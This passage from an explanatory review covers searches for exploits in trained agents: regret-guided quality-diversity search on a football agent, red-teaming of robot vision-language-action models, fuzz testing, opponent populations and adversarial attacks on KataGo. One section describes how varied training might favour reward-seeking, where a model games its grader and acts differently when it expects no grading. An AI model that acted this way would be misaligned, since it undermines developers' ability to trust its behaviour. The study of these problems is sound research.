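Suppose a stored level has the ball near the opponents' penalty area and a teammate standing just onside. TiZero passes and scores. The reference policy also scores, so the regret is 0. A small random change then moves the teammate behind the last defender. TiZero still passes, and the referee gives a free kick for offside. The reference policy instead runs at the goal and scores, so the regret rises to 1. The ball has hardly moved, so the new level belongs in the same cell and replaces the old one. The search has found an offside error even though no descriptor measures offside.

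The score therefore directs the search towards faults, while the grid spreads it over the pitch. Without a grid, the search might have tried only variations of one bad position. With the grid, it also had to find the worst level it could for a ball on the halfway line or beside TiZero's own goal. Ball position was a sensible descriptor because different parts of the pitch call for different skills, but it didn't have to match the faults.

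The diversity terms in PSRO mostly lack this guidance because they reward difference itself. Regret is closer to the score Global PSRO uses to choose among candidates, because both measure damage to the agents under test.

### What the search could have missed

A full grid means that the search has found a level for every ball position, but it gives very little information about the other 40 coordinates. A grid covering all 42 would be impractical, because even splitting each coordinate in half would produce about 4.4 trillion cells. Mouret and Clune describe the feature space in MAP-Elites as low-dimensional by design.

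Each cell also keeps only one level per reference policy. If one level exposes an offside error and another with the same ball position exposes an own goal, the cell keeps the one with the higher regret. The other fault appears in the archive only if a level that exposes it has the highest regret in a neighbouring cell or is kept for another reference policy.

A more serious limit is that the search can only find faults that some reference policy avoids or exploits. If all 51 policies play a position as badly as TiZero does, the estimated regret is 0. This is plausible because 48 of them are earlier versions of TiZero and may share its habits. If TiZero has a weakness that only a very strange opponent brings out, like the runner's, none of the 51 is likely to play as that opponent would. The later versions also exposed more severe faults than the early ones, which suggests that policies stronger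 than any of the 51 would have exposed more.

The score also counts only goals within 128 steps. Levels with high regret tended to have the ball near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. TiZero may be weakest there, but the score would have missed a midfield mistake that led to a goal two minutes later.

The search also placed the players directly in these positions, rather than reaching them through play. An opponent in a real match controls only its own ten outfield players, while a level also sets where TiZero's ten stand. Some of the positions may therefore never arise from kick-off, whatever the opponent does. This matters less for general habits such as constant sprinting, which an opponent could exploit in any match.

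Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on these levels for future work, so their results don't show whether it would have fixed the faults or only moved them to other situations. They also didn't test a search that maximises regret without a grid. Both baselines removed the gradual improvement of stored levels, so the comparison shows that improving levels gradually helped, but it doesn't show that diversity did.

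### The same search without the grid

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made that missing comparison in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, though for robot arms instead of game players. They tested three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. All three succeeded more than 96% of the time on ten standard pick-and-place tasks. The search varied 25 parameters, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, to find environments where the robot often failed.

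The researchers took the descriptors from the model under test, the robot's neural network. They recorded the activity in its last hidden layer at the start of each attempt and reduced it to the two combinations of values that varied most. Two environments count as different if the network responds to them differently, so nobody has to guess in advance whether lighting or object position will matter. But the two numbers captured only about half of the variation in the network's activity.

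The quality-diversity search was compared with a failure-only search, which used the same optimiser without the grid, and with random changes around the standard set-up. Each method had 3,200 attempts. On two of the models, the failure-only search found about as many environments that caused failures as the quality-diversity search did, but they clustered around a few set-ups. On the third and most robust model, the quality-diversity search found more failures. Its environments were also more varied for all three models when measured with a separate image network, which is better evidence than variety on its own grid would be.

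Variety without direction did badly. When the researchers drew all 25 numbers evenly from their full ranges, the environments were so strange that the robots nearly always failed. An environment counted only if the robot succeeded at least once in four attempts, and for one model this method found no environment that counted. The researchers needed this rule because they wanted successful attempts to train on, but it also excludes any weakness that makes the robot fail every time. MADRID doesn't need the rule, since a reference policy that succeeds shows the task is possible.

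Zhao, Chen and colleagues then retrained each model on its own successful attempts in the environments each search had found. They kept some environments back for testing. The table shows success rates in the test environments from the random and failure-only searches, which the quality-diversity search had no part in choosing:

| Model and test environments | No retraining | Retrained on random | Retrained on failure-only | Retrained on quality-diversity |
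|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST, random | 29% | 39% | 38% | 49% |
| π₀-FAST, failure-only | 28% | 38% | 25% | 30% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, random | 56% | 82% | 69% | 78% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, failure-only | 46% | 53% | 48% | 76% |
| π₀.₅, random | 77% | 78% | 83% | 88% |
| π₀.₅, failure-only | 55% | 49% | 69% | 58% |

Of the three kinds of retraining, only retraining on the quality-diversity environments helped in all six rows, but it gave the best result in only three. In the failure-only environments, each kind of retraining was best for a different model. Varied failures seem to be the safer choice of training data, but they don't reliably protect against the failures that a more narrowly focused search finds. The researchers tested the retrained models only on environments they had already collected and didn't run a new search against them.

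### Novelty without a score

If MADRID can find faults outside its descriptors because it uses a score, then a search for novelty alone should depend much more on choosing the right descriptors. Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this in *Abandoning Objectives*, the main early study of novelty search. They evolved small neural networks to steer a robot through mazes full of dead ends that come close to the goal. A conventional search, which rewarded the robot for finishing near the goal, got stuck in those dead ends and solved the harder maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which rewarded the robot for finishing where no earlier robot had, solved it in 39 of 40.

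The descriptor suited this problem unusually well because it was the robot's final position, and the goal was also a position. A search that keeps reaching new places in a closed maze will eventually reach the goal. To find an unknown exploit the same way, the search would need a descriptor that already separates the exploit from ordinary play.

Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the maze's outer walls. The goal and the descriptor stayed the same, but novelty search now succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could keep earning novelty forever by wandering in a slightly different direction outside the maze. The conventional search succeeded in 2 of 100 runs, so novelty search had lost its advantage but was no worse than the alternative.

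When the descriptor recorded the robot's position 200 times during a run, which gave 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the closed maze without any significant loss of speed. It also solved the maze with a very coarse descriptor that had only 16 possible final squares, but took about three times as long.

Using the robot's distance from the goal as the descriptor did far more damage, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. The search treats two robots at the same distance as copies and discards one, even if they are in different corridors and the discarded one was on the only route to the goal. Lehman and Stanley conclude that treating different behaviours as the same harms a search when it hides the intermediate steps the search needs, and helps when the differences are irrelevant to the task.

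Other work found similar problems. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), groups of robots had to share a charging station. Novelty search did relatively poorly with a larger descriptor whose features were unrelated to one another, and significantly better with two features closely tied to the task. But in another of the paper's experiments, it did well despite a larger descriptor. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) cites three earlier studies in which a vast behaviour space, or one with irrelevant dimensions, could make novelty search perform poorly. Its remedy is to add a task score, as quality-diversity algorithms also do.

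*BR-NS* (2021) reports that the descriptors used with novelty search usually have fewer than eight dimensions. Choosing a few features closely tied to the task is reasonable if the aim is to solve the task. It is harder to choose them when the aim is to find exploits, because nobody knows beforehand which features the exploits involve.

### Learned descriptors and distances between states

One alternative is to learn the descriptors from data. AURORA, the method in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021), does this for robots by alternating between two phases:

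1. Run a quality-diversity search as usual, recording the robot's raw sensor data for each policy. An encoder compresses those data into a few numbers, which serve as the descriptors.
2. Retrain the encoder on the data from the policies now in the archive. Then recalculate all the descriptors and continue the search.

The descriptors improve as the archive gains more kinds of behaviour. Almost any data compression method can serve as the encoder, according to *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022).

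Learned descriptors remove the designer's choice of features but still lose information. An encoder that must rebuild its input from a few numbers will normally keep whatever varies most. In football, that is probably the ball's location and the teams' general shape. Whether one attacker is a step ahead of the last defender accounts for very little of the variation, although it decides whether a pass is offside. Learned descriptors might therefore merge situations whose difference an exploit depends on, and a designer might find this harder to notice because the numbers have no obvious meaning.

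Results from robot control suggest that learned descriptors can compete with hand-made ones but don't always beat them. *AutoQD* (2025) finds descriptors automatically and often produced the most varied populations in its comparison, though their average quality was somewhat lower. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, however, its policies scored well on average but hand-made descriptors led to more variety. These tasks have no opponent, so they don't show whether a method finds weaknesses in another agent.

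Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, propose measuring the distance between the states that two policies reach. They give the example of a footballer who stands idle near his own goal and takes random actions that have no effect. A diversity measure that compares actions would count this as a new strategy, even though the team plays exactly as before.

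Comparing how often policies visit each state doesn't fully solve the problem either. Imagine three routes across a grid that have no squares in common. One follows the top edge, another runs right beside it, and the third follows the opposite edge. A measure that only checks for shared squares rates the second and third routes as equally different from the first. Fu and colleagues therefore use

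$$D(\pi_i,\pi_j)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\gamma}\big[g(d(s,s'))\big]$$

where s is a state that policy πᵢ reaches, s′ is one that πⱼ reaches, and γ determines how the measure pairs them. The distance between the two states is d, and g is an increasing function that rescales it. In their own example, two routes near the diagonal of a five-by-five grid are 5.7 apart by one version of this measure, while a diagonal route and one along the edge are 11.3 apart. Some measures based on actions give the opposite order.

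They then trained sets of four policies on three football exercises and counted the different passing routes in each set. The method with a learned distance averaged 3.0 routes in every exercise. The same method with a comparison of actions in place of the learned distance averaged 2.7, 2.3 and 1.7, and ordinary training repeated with different random seeds averaged 2.7, 1.7 and 2.0. Each method had only three runs, so some of these differences could be chance. The advantage was clearer with ten policies in the easiest exercise, where the learned-distance method found 5.7 routes and the best competitor found 3.7.

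This approach should do better than action-based bonuses at leading training into visibly different states. But it requires a list of the relevant objects and their positions, and the distance depends on how those measurements are scaled. A larger distance also doesn't necessarily mean a more important difference. Moving a whole team ten metres left produces a much greater distance than moving one attacker one step offside. Fu and colleagues leave competitive games for future work, so their experiments don't show whether more distant states contain more exploits.

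### Counting faults in trained agents

Software-testing researchers have measured more directly whether quality-diversity search finds more faults than other methods. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) searched for starting conditions that made trained agents fail at three tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking over obstacles, and driving a taxi around a grid. Their MAP-Elites search scored starting conditions higher when the agent earned less reward. The descriptors measured the agent's behaviour, such as where the spacecraft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling.

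The table shows how many more or fewer faults each method found than random testing, with 5,000 tests per method. MDPFuzz is a testing method that favours unfamiliar sequences of states.

| | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Spacecraft | Up to +206% | Up to +152% | About the same |
| Taxi | Up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty search did best on the walking robot task, but its results varied more between runs, and it did worse than random testing on the taxi task.

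Mazouni and colleagues also repeated the walking experiment with four different pairs of descriptors. Depending on the pair, novelty search found anywhere from 20% fewer faults than random testing to 90% more, while MAP-Elites always found more, by 11.5% to 30%. The choice of descriptors mattered much less when a score also guided the search, which supports the explanation for MADRID's success. However, all four pairs were sensible measurements that other researchers had designed for this robot, so the result doesn't show what would happen with irrelevant descriptors.

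The spacecraft results show that a search can spread out along the measured dimensions without finding very different failures. MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with faults than random testing did, but the final states of the failed landings were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the terrain. The grid measured only the first contact with the ground, so it counted these landings as different faults.

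A larger comparison was less favourable to quality-diversity search. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared six methods, including the quality-diversity method from Mazouni and colleagues and an updated version of MDPFuzz. They gave each method 12 hours instead of a fixed number of tests. They estimated the number of crash types by grouping crashes with similar movements. The table shows average results for the walking robot and for CARLA, a driving simulator.

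| | Random | MDPFuzz | Quality-diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking: tests run | 444,764 | 359,301 | 131,919 |
| Walking: crashes found | 8,026 | 11,945 | 7,330 |
| Walking: crashes per 100 tests | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Walking: crash types | 15.8 | 13.0 | 16.4 |
| Driving: tests run | 2,377 | 1,909 | 2,175 |
| Driving: crashes found | 157 | 291 | 195 |
| Driving: crashes per 100 tests | 6.6 | 15.2 | 9.0 |
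| Driving: crash types | 6.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

With the walking robot, a test from the quality-diversity search was about three times as likely to find a crash as a random one. But the search ran fewer than a third as many tests in the same time, so it found slightly fewer crashes in total. It did better than random testing in the driving simulator, although its results varied widely between runs. Across all the tasks, Kang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two methods in either the number or the variety of crashes. Quality-diversity search therefore makes most sense when each test takes a long time, as it would with a real robot or a long match.

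MDPFuzz found the most crashes in the driving simulator but the fewest types, while random testing found about half as many crashes and three times as many types. Zhao, Chen and colleagues saw the same trade-off with their failure-only search, which kept returning to a few set-ups. The choice of method may therefore depend on whether a developer wants to know how often an agent can crash or in how many ways.

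The number of types also depends on how researchers count them. Kang and colleagues added another group only if it made the grouping at least 20% clearer, a rule that *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) also uses. *DeepHyperion* (2021) instead counts the cells of a feature grid that contain at least one failure. An offside error and an own goal would then count as one failure if the ball was in the same place, while the same offside error in two places would count as two. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that comparing the diversity produced by different behaviour measures always requires choosing one of those measures or another, so any count of fault types depends at least partly on somebody's choice of descriptors.

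Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more robust agent could complete the task from the same starting conditions. Like MADRID's reference policies, this check excludes impossible tasks, but it also excludes any weakness the two agents share. Even with this check, the starting conditions that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods. That gives testers a good reason to use more than one method, though it doesn't prove that each method found different weaknesses, because different starting conditions can expose the same fault.

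## How many opponents are enough?

Developers can also make training more varied by adding opponents, without rewarding difference or searching a grid. Opponents that start from different random networks often learn to play differently. Developers have to train every opponent, so the extra computation is easy to predict. The benefit depends on how many distinct strategies the game allows, and how many of them an agent has to face before it stops cycling through the same strategies.

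### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy playing have a common shape. The shape comes from stacking all of a game's strategies (policies that never randomise) by general strength, with the strongest at the top. The stack is wider at levels of strength with more cycles. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because mediocre players can have many styles, each of which counters some of the others. The stack narrows again towards the top, where skill matters more than style.

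A small version has five moves: rock, paper, scissors, the resigning move that loses to everything, and X, which beats everything. X is alone at the top, rock, paper and scissors form a cycle in the middle, and resigning is alone at the bottom.

The simplest guarantee assumes strict layers, in which every strategy beats every strategy in the layers below, so cycles occur only within a layer. Going down from the top, the layers never get smaller until the widest one, and never get larger after it. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeats two steps:

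1. Find a strategy that beats every member of the population.
2. Put it in the place of an old member.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this process keeps progressing to the top if the population is at least as large as the widest layer. If some member is already above the widest layer, the population only has to be as large as the highest layer reached.

A newcomer that beats every member can't come from a lower layer than the best of them. Newcomers can come from the same layer only a limited number of times, because each has to beat all the members already there. Once the population contains the whole layer, the next newcomer must come from a higher one. This argument works if the oldest members leave first, as they do in the paper's experiments. A population that always dropped its latest addition could keep cycling at any size.

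In the miniature game, self-play has a population of one and can cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever if the learner never tries X. The widest layer has three moves, so a population of three guarantees progress, although two would be enough because X is the only move that beats both moves in any pair of the three.

Few real games have strict layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues also sort strategies into Nash clusters. The strategies used in the game's equilibrium form the first cluster. Removing them and solving the remaining game gives the second, and so on. If a population contains an entire cluster, a strategy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster.

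### How the number grows

The widest layer can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues show this by asking how much information two players can exchange before a win or a loss becomes impossible. If each player can send *n* bits, they can build about 2ⁿ strategies as follows:

1. Give each strategy a number, which it spells out with its opening moves.
2. Have it read the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
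3. Have it look up the pair in a table that lists who should win, and play to produce that result.

The table can contain any pattern of wins, draws and losses, so it can include a cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies. Rock-paper-scissors allows no exchange of information, because the first move settles the result. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. In Go, each player can fill half the board in any order, which conveys at least 1,000 bits, and the designated loser can then resign. Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Ten minutes of a video game such as StarCraft II allows an estimated 36,000 bits, based on 60 tiny movements a second.

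In a game with strict layers, the whole cycle must lie in one layer, because no strategy can beat a strategy from a higher layer. A learner starting near the bottom would then need a population of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies for the guarantee to hold.

But escaping a long cycle doesn't always require a large population. In the cycle that Czarnecki and colleagues describe, each strategy beats all the earlier ones, except that the first beats the last. A population of the last two strategies would be enough to escape it, because the first strategy loses to the second-to-last.

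Other patterns can keep much larger populations cycling. Suppose five strategies form a circle and each beats the two before it. A population of the latest two can cycle forever, because the next strategy always beats both. A circle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 strategies, each beating the half of the others that come just before it, could keep a population of nearly 2⁹⁹⁹ cycling.

This is a worst case, like the games in which PSRO may have to add every policy. No sensible Go program would spend 180 moves encoding a number. Czarnecki and colleagues place such strategies at intermediate levels of strength and expect far fewer cycles among strong players. They found some support for this in tic-tac-toe, where the guaranteed cycle length fell quickly as they restricted players to strategies that look further ahead. An agent that starts by imitating good human players, or that searches ahead, may therefore need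 fewer opponents.

Czarnecki and colleagues also conclude that asking agents to form cycles, for example by losing to some opponents, is likely to fail because there are too many ways to lose without teaching the other agents anything. This conclusion applies to diversity terms.

### Testing the shape

Tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ behaviorally different strategies, so nobody can list them all. Czarnecki and colleagues instead sampled about 1,000 players for each of several small board games. They used search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose, and recorded the results for each game in a payoff table. The tables showed the expected shape, as did a table of StarCraft II agents from AlphaStar's training. The bottom of the shape is narrow in the board games partly because the samples included programs that tried to lose.

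They then tested different population sizes using only the players in each table. Each run started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but above a critical size, which depended on the game, training reached the strongest player in almost every real game they tried.

Some games did not fit this pattern. In the disc game, a continuous variant of rock-paper-scissors, no population size prevented cycling. In Blotto, the Nash clusters grew larger at higher skill levels, because stronger play requires mixing over more ways of dividing the coins. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, seemed to behave like Blotto. In some of the games that researchers use to test diversity terms, a larger population may therefore become more necessary as players improve.

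The theory also assumes a symmetric, zero-sum game with deterministic results, and a learner that can always find a strategy that beats every member of the population when one exists. PSRO's best responses only have to win on average against a mixture of opponents, so they may lose to some of them.

The assumption about strength is the most doubtful one for exploits. With strict layers, a generally weak strategy could never beat a strong one. But the contorted blocker beat a well-trained runner, although it almost always lost to the weaker, blinded runner. Nash clusters allow such upsets, but they guarantee less. In the earlier game with strategies A to E, C and D form the strongest cluster, yet E, from the next cluster, beats D by 4. So moving to a stronger cluster doesn't limit how badly an individual policy can lose.

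Czarnecki and colleagues recognise that learning algorithms can find strategies that beat a population but are still highly exploitable. They mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

### Twenty to eighty opponents in Laser Tag

Czempin and Gleave tested the effect of population size by training each main agent against *n* opponents, then training new attackers against the finished agents. The first stage alternated between training the opponents to beat the current agent and training the agent to beat all of the current opponents. The opponents had the same network design and goal, and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

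The researchers trained five agents for each setting, with 25 million steps for each agent and each of its opponents. They then froze the agents and trained three new attackers against each one for up to 50 million steps.

The first game was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating agents trained by self-play. The results varied widely, and some self-play agents were hard to beat.

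Attackers generally needed more steps with populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents than against self-play, although the measurements were noisy. With 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as many. Adding opponents made less relative difference when the population was already large.

This protection required training 80 opponents as well as the main agent, which took 81 times as many steps as training the main agent alone, or about 2 billion more. The attacker then needed less than 15 million extra steps, so the defender used more than 130 extra steps for each one it added to the attack. Czempin and Gleave argue that this may be acceptable if a developer can limit how often outsiders play against the agent. They also say that more self-play usually doesn't help once training has converged, but they did not test self-play with the same total number of steps.

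The population-trained agents were harder to beat early on, but attackers that kept training eventually won against them on average. Against self-play agents, the attackers' average score began to fall after about 20 million steps, so these agents looked more robust at the end. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training against self-play agents was less stable. The decline doesn't protect a defender, because an attacker can stop training and use its best saved version.

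### Two opponents in Simple Push

The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the target. The defender knows which one, while the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. The aggressor scores more when it is closer to the target than the defender is.

The original game was so simple that attackers found no exploit, so Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless symbols. The symbols did not affect the score, and a perfect player would ignore them. With 50 possible symbols, an attacker in the defender's role scored almost twice as much against a self-play agent as the agent's usual opponent did.

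Training the aggressor against just two opponents removed most of this advantage. Attackers needed at least as many training steps as the aggressor had taken before they outperformed its training opponents. Even after twice as many steps, the attack was not particularly strong. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 did no better than two.

Czempin and Gleave offer two explanations. The game may allow only a few high-level strategies, so a second opponent covers most of what the first leaves out. Alternatively, very little variety may be enough to remove the weakness created by the extra channel. For example, if two opponents use the symbols differently, the agent may learn that the symbols are unreliable. Laser Tag allows more variation in the details of play, which could be why larger populations kept helping there.

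### Number and difference

These experiments varied the number of opponents but did not reward them for being different from one another. The opponents differed only because of chance and changes in the main agent, so some of the 80 may have played almost identically.

Random seeds are an inefficient way to find rare styles. Suppose one seed in 100 leads to a particular style and the seeds are independent. A population of 20 has an 18% chance of including the style, and a population of 80 has a 55% chance. Raising the chance to 95% takes 299 opponents. A diversity term could find the style with far fewer opponents if it rewarded the right difference, but it might add many irrelevant variations if it didn't.

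Czempin and Gleave ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if training made them as different from one another as possible. Anne and colleagues found in tournament experiments that choosing opponents by their results worked better than choosing them by behaviour or at random, which suggests that the kind of difference matters. But they did not train a new attacker against each finished policy.

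Variety can also come from keeping old opponents. In *Digital Red Queen*, training against ten past champions instead of one greatly reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles, even though the champions were not rewarded for differing from each other.

### Populations of disturbances

Smaller populations were enough in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020), where the opponents disturbed a simulated robot's movements. At each step, an adversary added a limited amount to the robot's actions and earned reward when the robot did badly.

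Vinitsky and colleagues use the example of a robot walking east in a crosswind to explain why several adversaries help. If a single adversary always pushes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction. An adversary that changes direction at random at every step doesn't solve this, because its pushes tend to cancel out. With one adversary for each direction, the robot can face a steady wind from either side and has to learn a more careful walk.

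Their method picks one adversary at random for each episode. As in Czempin and Gleave's experiments, the adversaries differ only in their initial networks and the randomness of training. When the researchers swapped adversaries between training runs, robots trained with one adversary did very badly against adversaries from other runs, while robots trained with three generally coped. This is a weaker test than training a new attacker, because the swapped adversaries had learned to disrupt other robots.

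They then tested the robots with altered friction on different parts of the body. The table shows average rewards in these tests over ten training runs. The last column is for robots that trained with random changes to friction and body mass instead of an adversary.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random friction and mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
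| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training with three adversaries gave better results than training with one in every row, although the difference for Ant was small. Five did better than three only for Half-Cheetah. In a longer series with Hopper, the reward rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined as the number increased to 11.

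The researchers kept the total number of training steps constant, so each adversary in a population of 11 received about a quarter as much training as each in a population of three. The agent may then have spent its time beating weak adversaries, though the researchers did not establish that this caused the decline. Czempin and Gleave avoided this problem by giving every opponent the full number of steps, which took much more computation in total. They also suggest that small disturbances allow fewer distinct strategies than a second player does. The best population size under a fixed budget may therefore be much smaller than the best size when more computing power is available.

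The Half-Cheetah result in the last column shows that variety chosen by a designer can hurt performance. The robot trained on random friction and mass did much worse than one trained without variation. It also did worse on the range of conditions it had trained on, because it had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of performance elsewhere. With a different friction range, random variation gave the best results. Training an agent on a wider range of conditions doesn't ensure that it learns to handle all of them.

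Vinitsky and colleagues also ask whether one adversary could replace the population if it received a random input at the start, so that it could push north for some inputs and south for others. The number of networks can therefore understate the variety in training, though it can also overstate it if, for example, 80 opponents are similar.

### What works against everyone

Each opponent is effectively a different environment for a player, so adding opponents changes which skills are worth learning. Suppose a runner plays 1,000 practice games. Against a single blocker, it can practise a trick that works only on that blocker in all 1,000. If the games are split evenly among 100 blockers, it can practise each such trick in only ten, but it can still practise a general skill such as keeping its balance in every game. More variety should therefore favour general skills, which is one reason to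 expect larger populations to produce more robust agents.

The same pressure applies to other strategies that work everywhere. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. These can include working out what the scoring process rewards and aiming for that instead of the task the developers intended, which is called reward-seeking.

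*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simpler model to show how this could happen. In each environment, the expected reward is

$$R=p\,g+(1-p)\,\ell$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model reasons about how to get reward, *g* is its average reward when it does, and ℓ is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Training increases *p* while *g* is greater than ℓ. But ℓ also rises with practice, and if it reaches *g* before *p* has grown much, reward-seeking stays rare.

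Extra environments can change the result of this race. If reasoning about reward carries over between environments and local skills don't, training in any environment strengthens that reasoning, while each local skill improves only in its own environment. With enough environments, reward-seeking then takes over even if it was very rare at the start, though it needs more environments the rarer it was.

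That conclusion depends on how well each kind of skill transfers. The model also assumes that learning the task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker, an assumption its author calls "probably pretty unrealistic". Many strategies that transfer well are desirable. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

Seeking reward is harmless in a board game whose score exactly matches its rules. But in a simulated game with a scoring bug, the bug may work against every opponent, so adding opponents would not discourage an agent from using it. With language models, the grader's preferences may differ from the developers' intentions, and a model that aims to please the grader may behave differently when it expects no grading.

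Experiments have not settled how common this is. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that signs of reward-seeking increased during one model's training, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That experiment compared stages of training rather than more and less varied training, so it doesn't test the prediction about variety. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

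## Does varied training withstand an attacker trained against the finished agent?

The clearest evidence comes from Go, where researchers have trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo, the strongest open-source program. KataGo's training was unusually varied even before the first of these attacks, and its developer later added examples of them. He didn't use a diversity term or a population of different opponents, so the attacks test only other kinds of variety.

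### The variety in KataGo's self-play

Before each move, KataGo searches ahead through possible continuations. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program looks at. The network learns from games the program plays against itself. KataGo's developer, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, lists the ways he varied those games:

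- The rules differ from game to game. Some games allow a player to capture their own stones, and there are two versions of superko, the rule against repeating an earlier board position.
- Half of the games (37.5% at first) use the full 19×19 board. The rest use sizes from 9×9 to 18×18.
- White's compensation for moving second is usually between 4 and 10 points, but 5% of games draw it from a much wider range.
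- In 5% of games, Black gets free extra moves at the start, up to three on a full board.
- The network picks the first moves of each game at random, in proportion to the probabilities it gives them. On a full board, this lasts for about 14 moves on average.
- In another 5% of games, the program draws between 3 and 10 completely random moves early on and plays the best of them, which produces very unusual openings.
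- In 2.5% of positions, the program tries a different move from the one it played and learns how to answer it.

KataGo's documentation describes two later additions. One steers random exploration towards moves to which the network gives a low, but not extremely low, probability, because the good moves it misses are usually among them. The other repeats a position more often in the training data if the search result differs greatly from the network's initial output.

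Wu mainly wanted KataGo to be useful to amateurs analysing their own games, so he aimed to train it on positions where both sides had played badly, in ways that "would never normally occur in high-level play". A developer worried about strange opponents might have chosen much the same settings.

But nearly all of this variety affects the start of the game or a single move. Only about one position in 800 leads to a completely random alternative move, and three quarters of these side branches stop there. For the rest of the game, the same network plays both sides and tries to win. An attack that needs dozens of odd moves in a row is about as hard to find this way as the end of the 20-choice corridor was for a random agent to reach.

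### Rings of stones

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a 2022 version of KataGo and trained an attacker against it, starting from a random network. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker, which found a more serious weakness.

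In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but it doesn't detect the danger in time. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% when it used 10 million. KataGo is far stronger than humans at both settings, yet the attacker loses to amateurs.

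The result also weakens the hope that strong players are safe from weak ones. KataGo beats human professionals but loses to the attacker, which amateurs can beat. Wang and colleagues point out that, according to the spinning-top theory, such cycles should become rarer as players improve.

Wu attributes the weakness to self-play producing too few rings for the network to learn about them. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he suggested that the network had learned a simple shortcut for judging whether a group can survive. The shortcut works in more than 99.9% of cases, so training rarely corrects it. He was over 70% confident that scarce data, together with the type of network KataGo used, was the main reason for the weakness.

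The variety in KataGo's training did little to reduce this scarcity. A smaller board or an unusual number of compensation points gives neither player a reason to build a ring. Random openings create odd positions, but both sides then play as well as they can, and good play seldom leads to a ring.

### Adding the known attack to training

The obvious remedy was to include rings in the training games. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions based on the attack. Wu added other examples as online players found them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

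This worked against the original attacker. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat that attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against this network, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each finished network. The table shows their main results and the earlier ones. The last column gives the computing power used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of that used to train the network.

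| Network under attack | Visits per move | Kind of attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Ring | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
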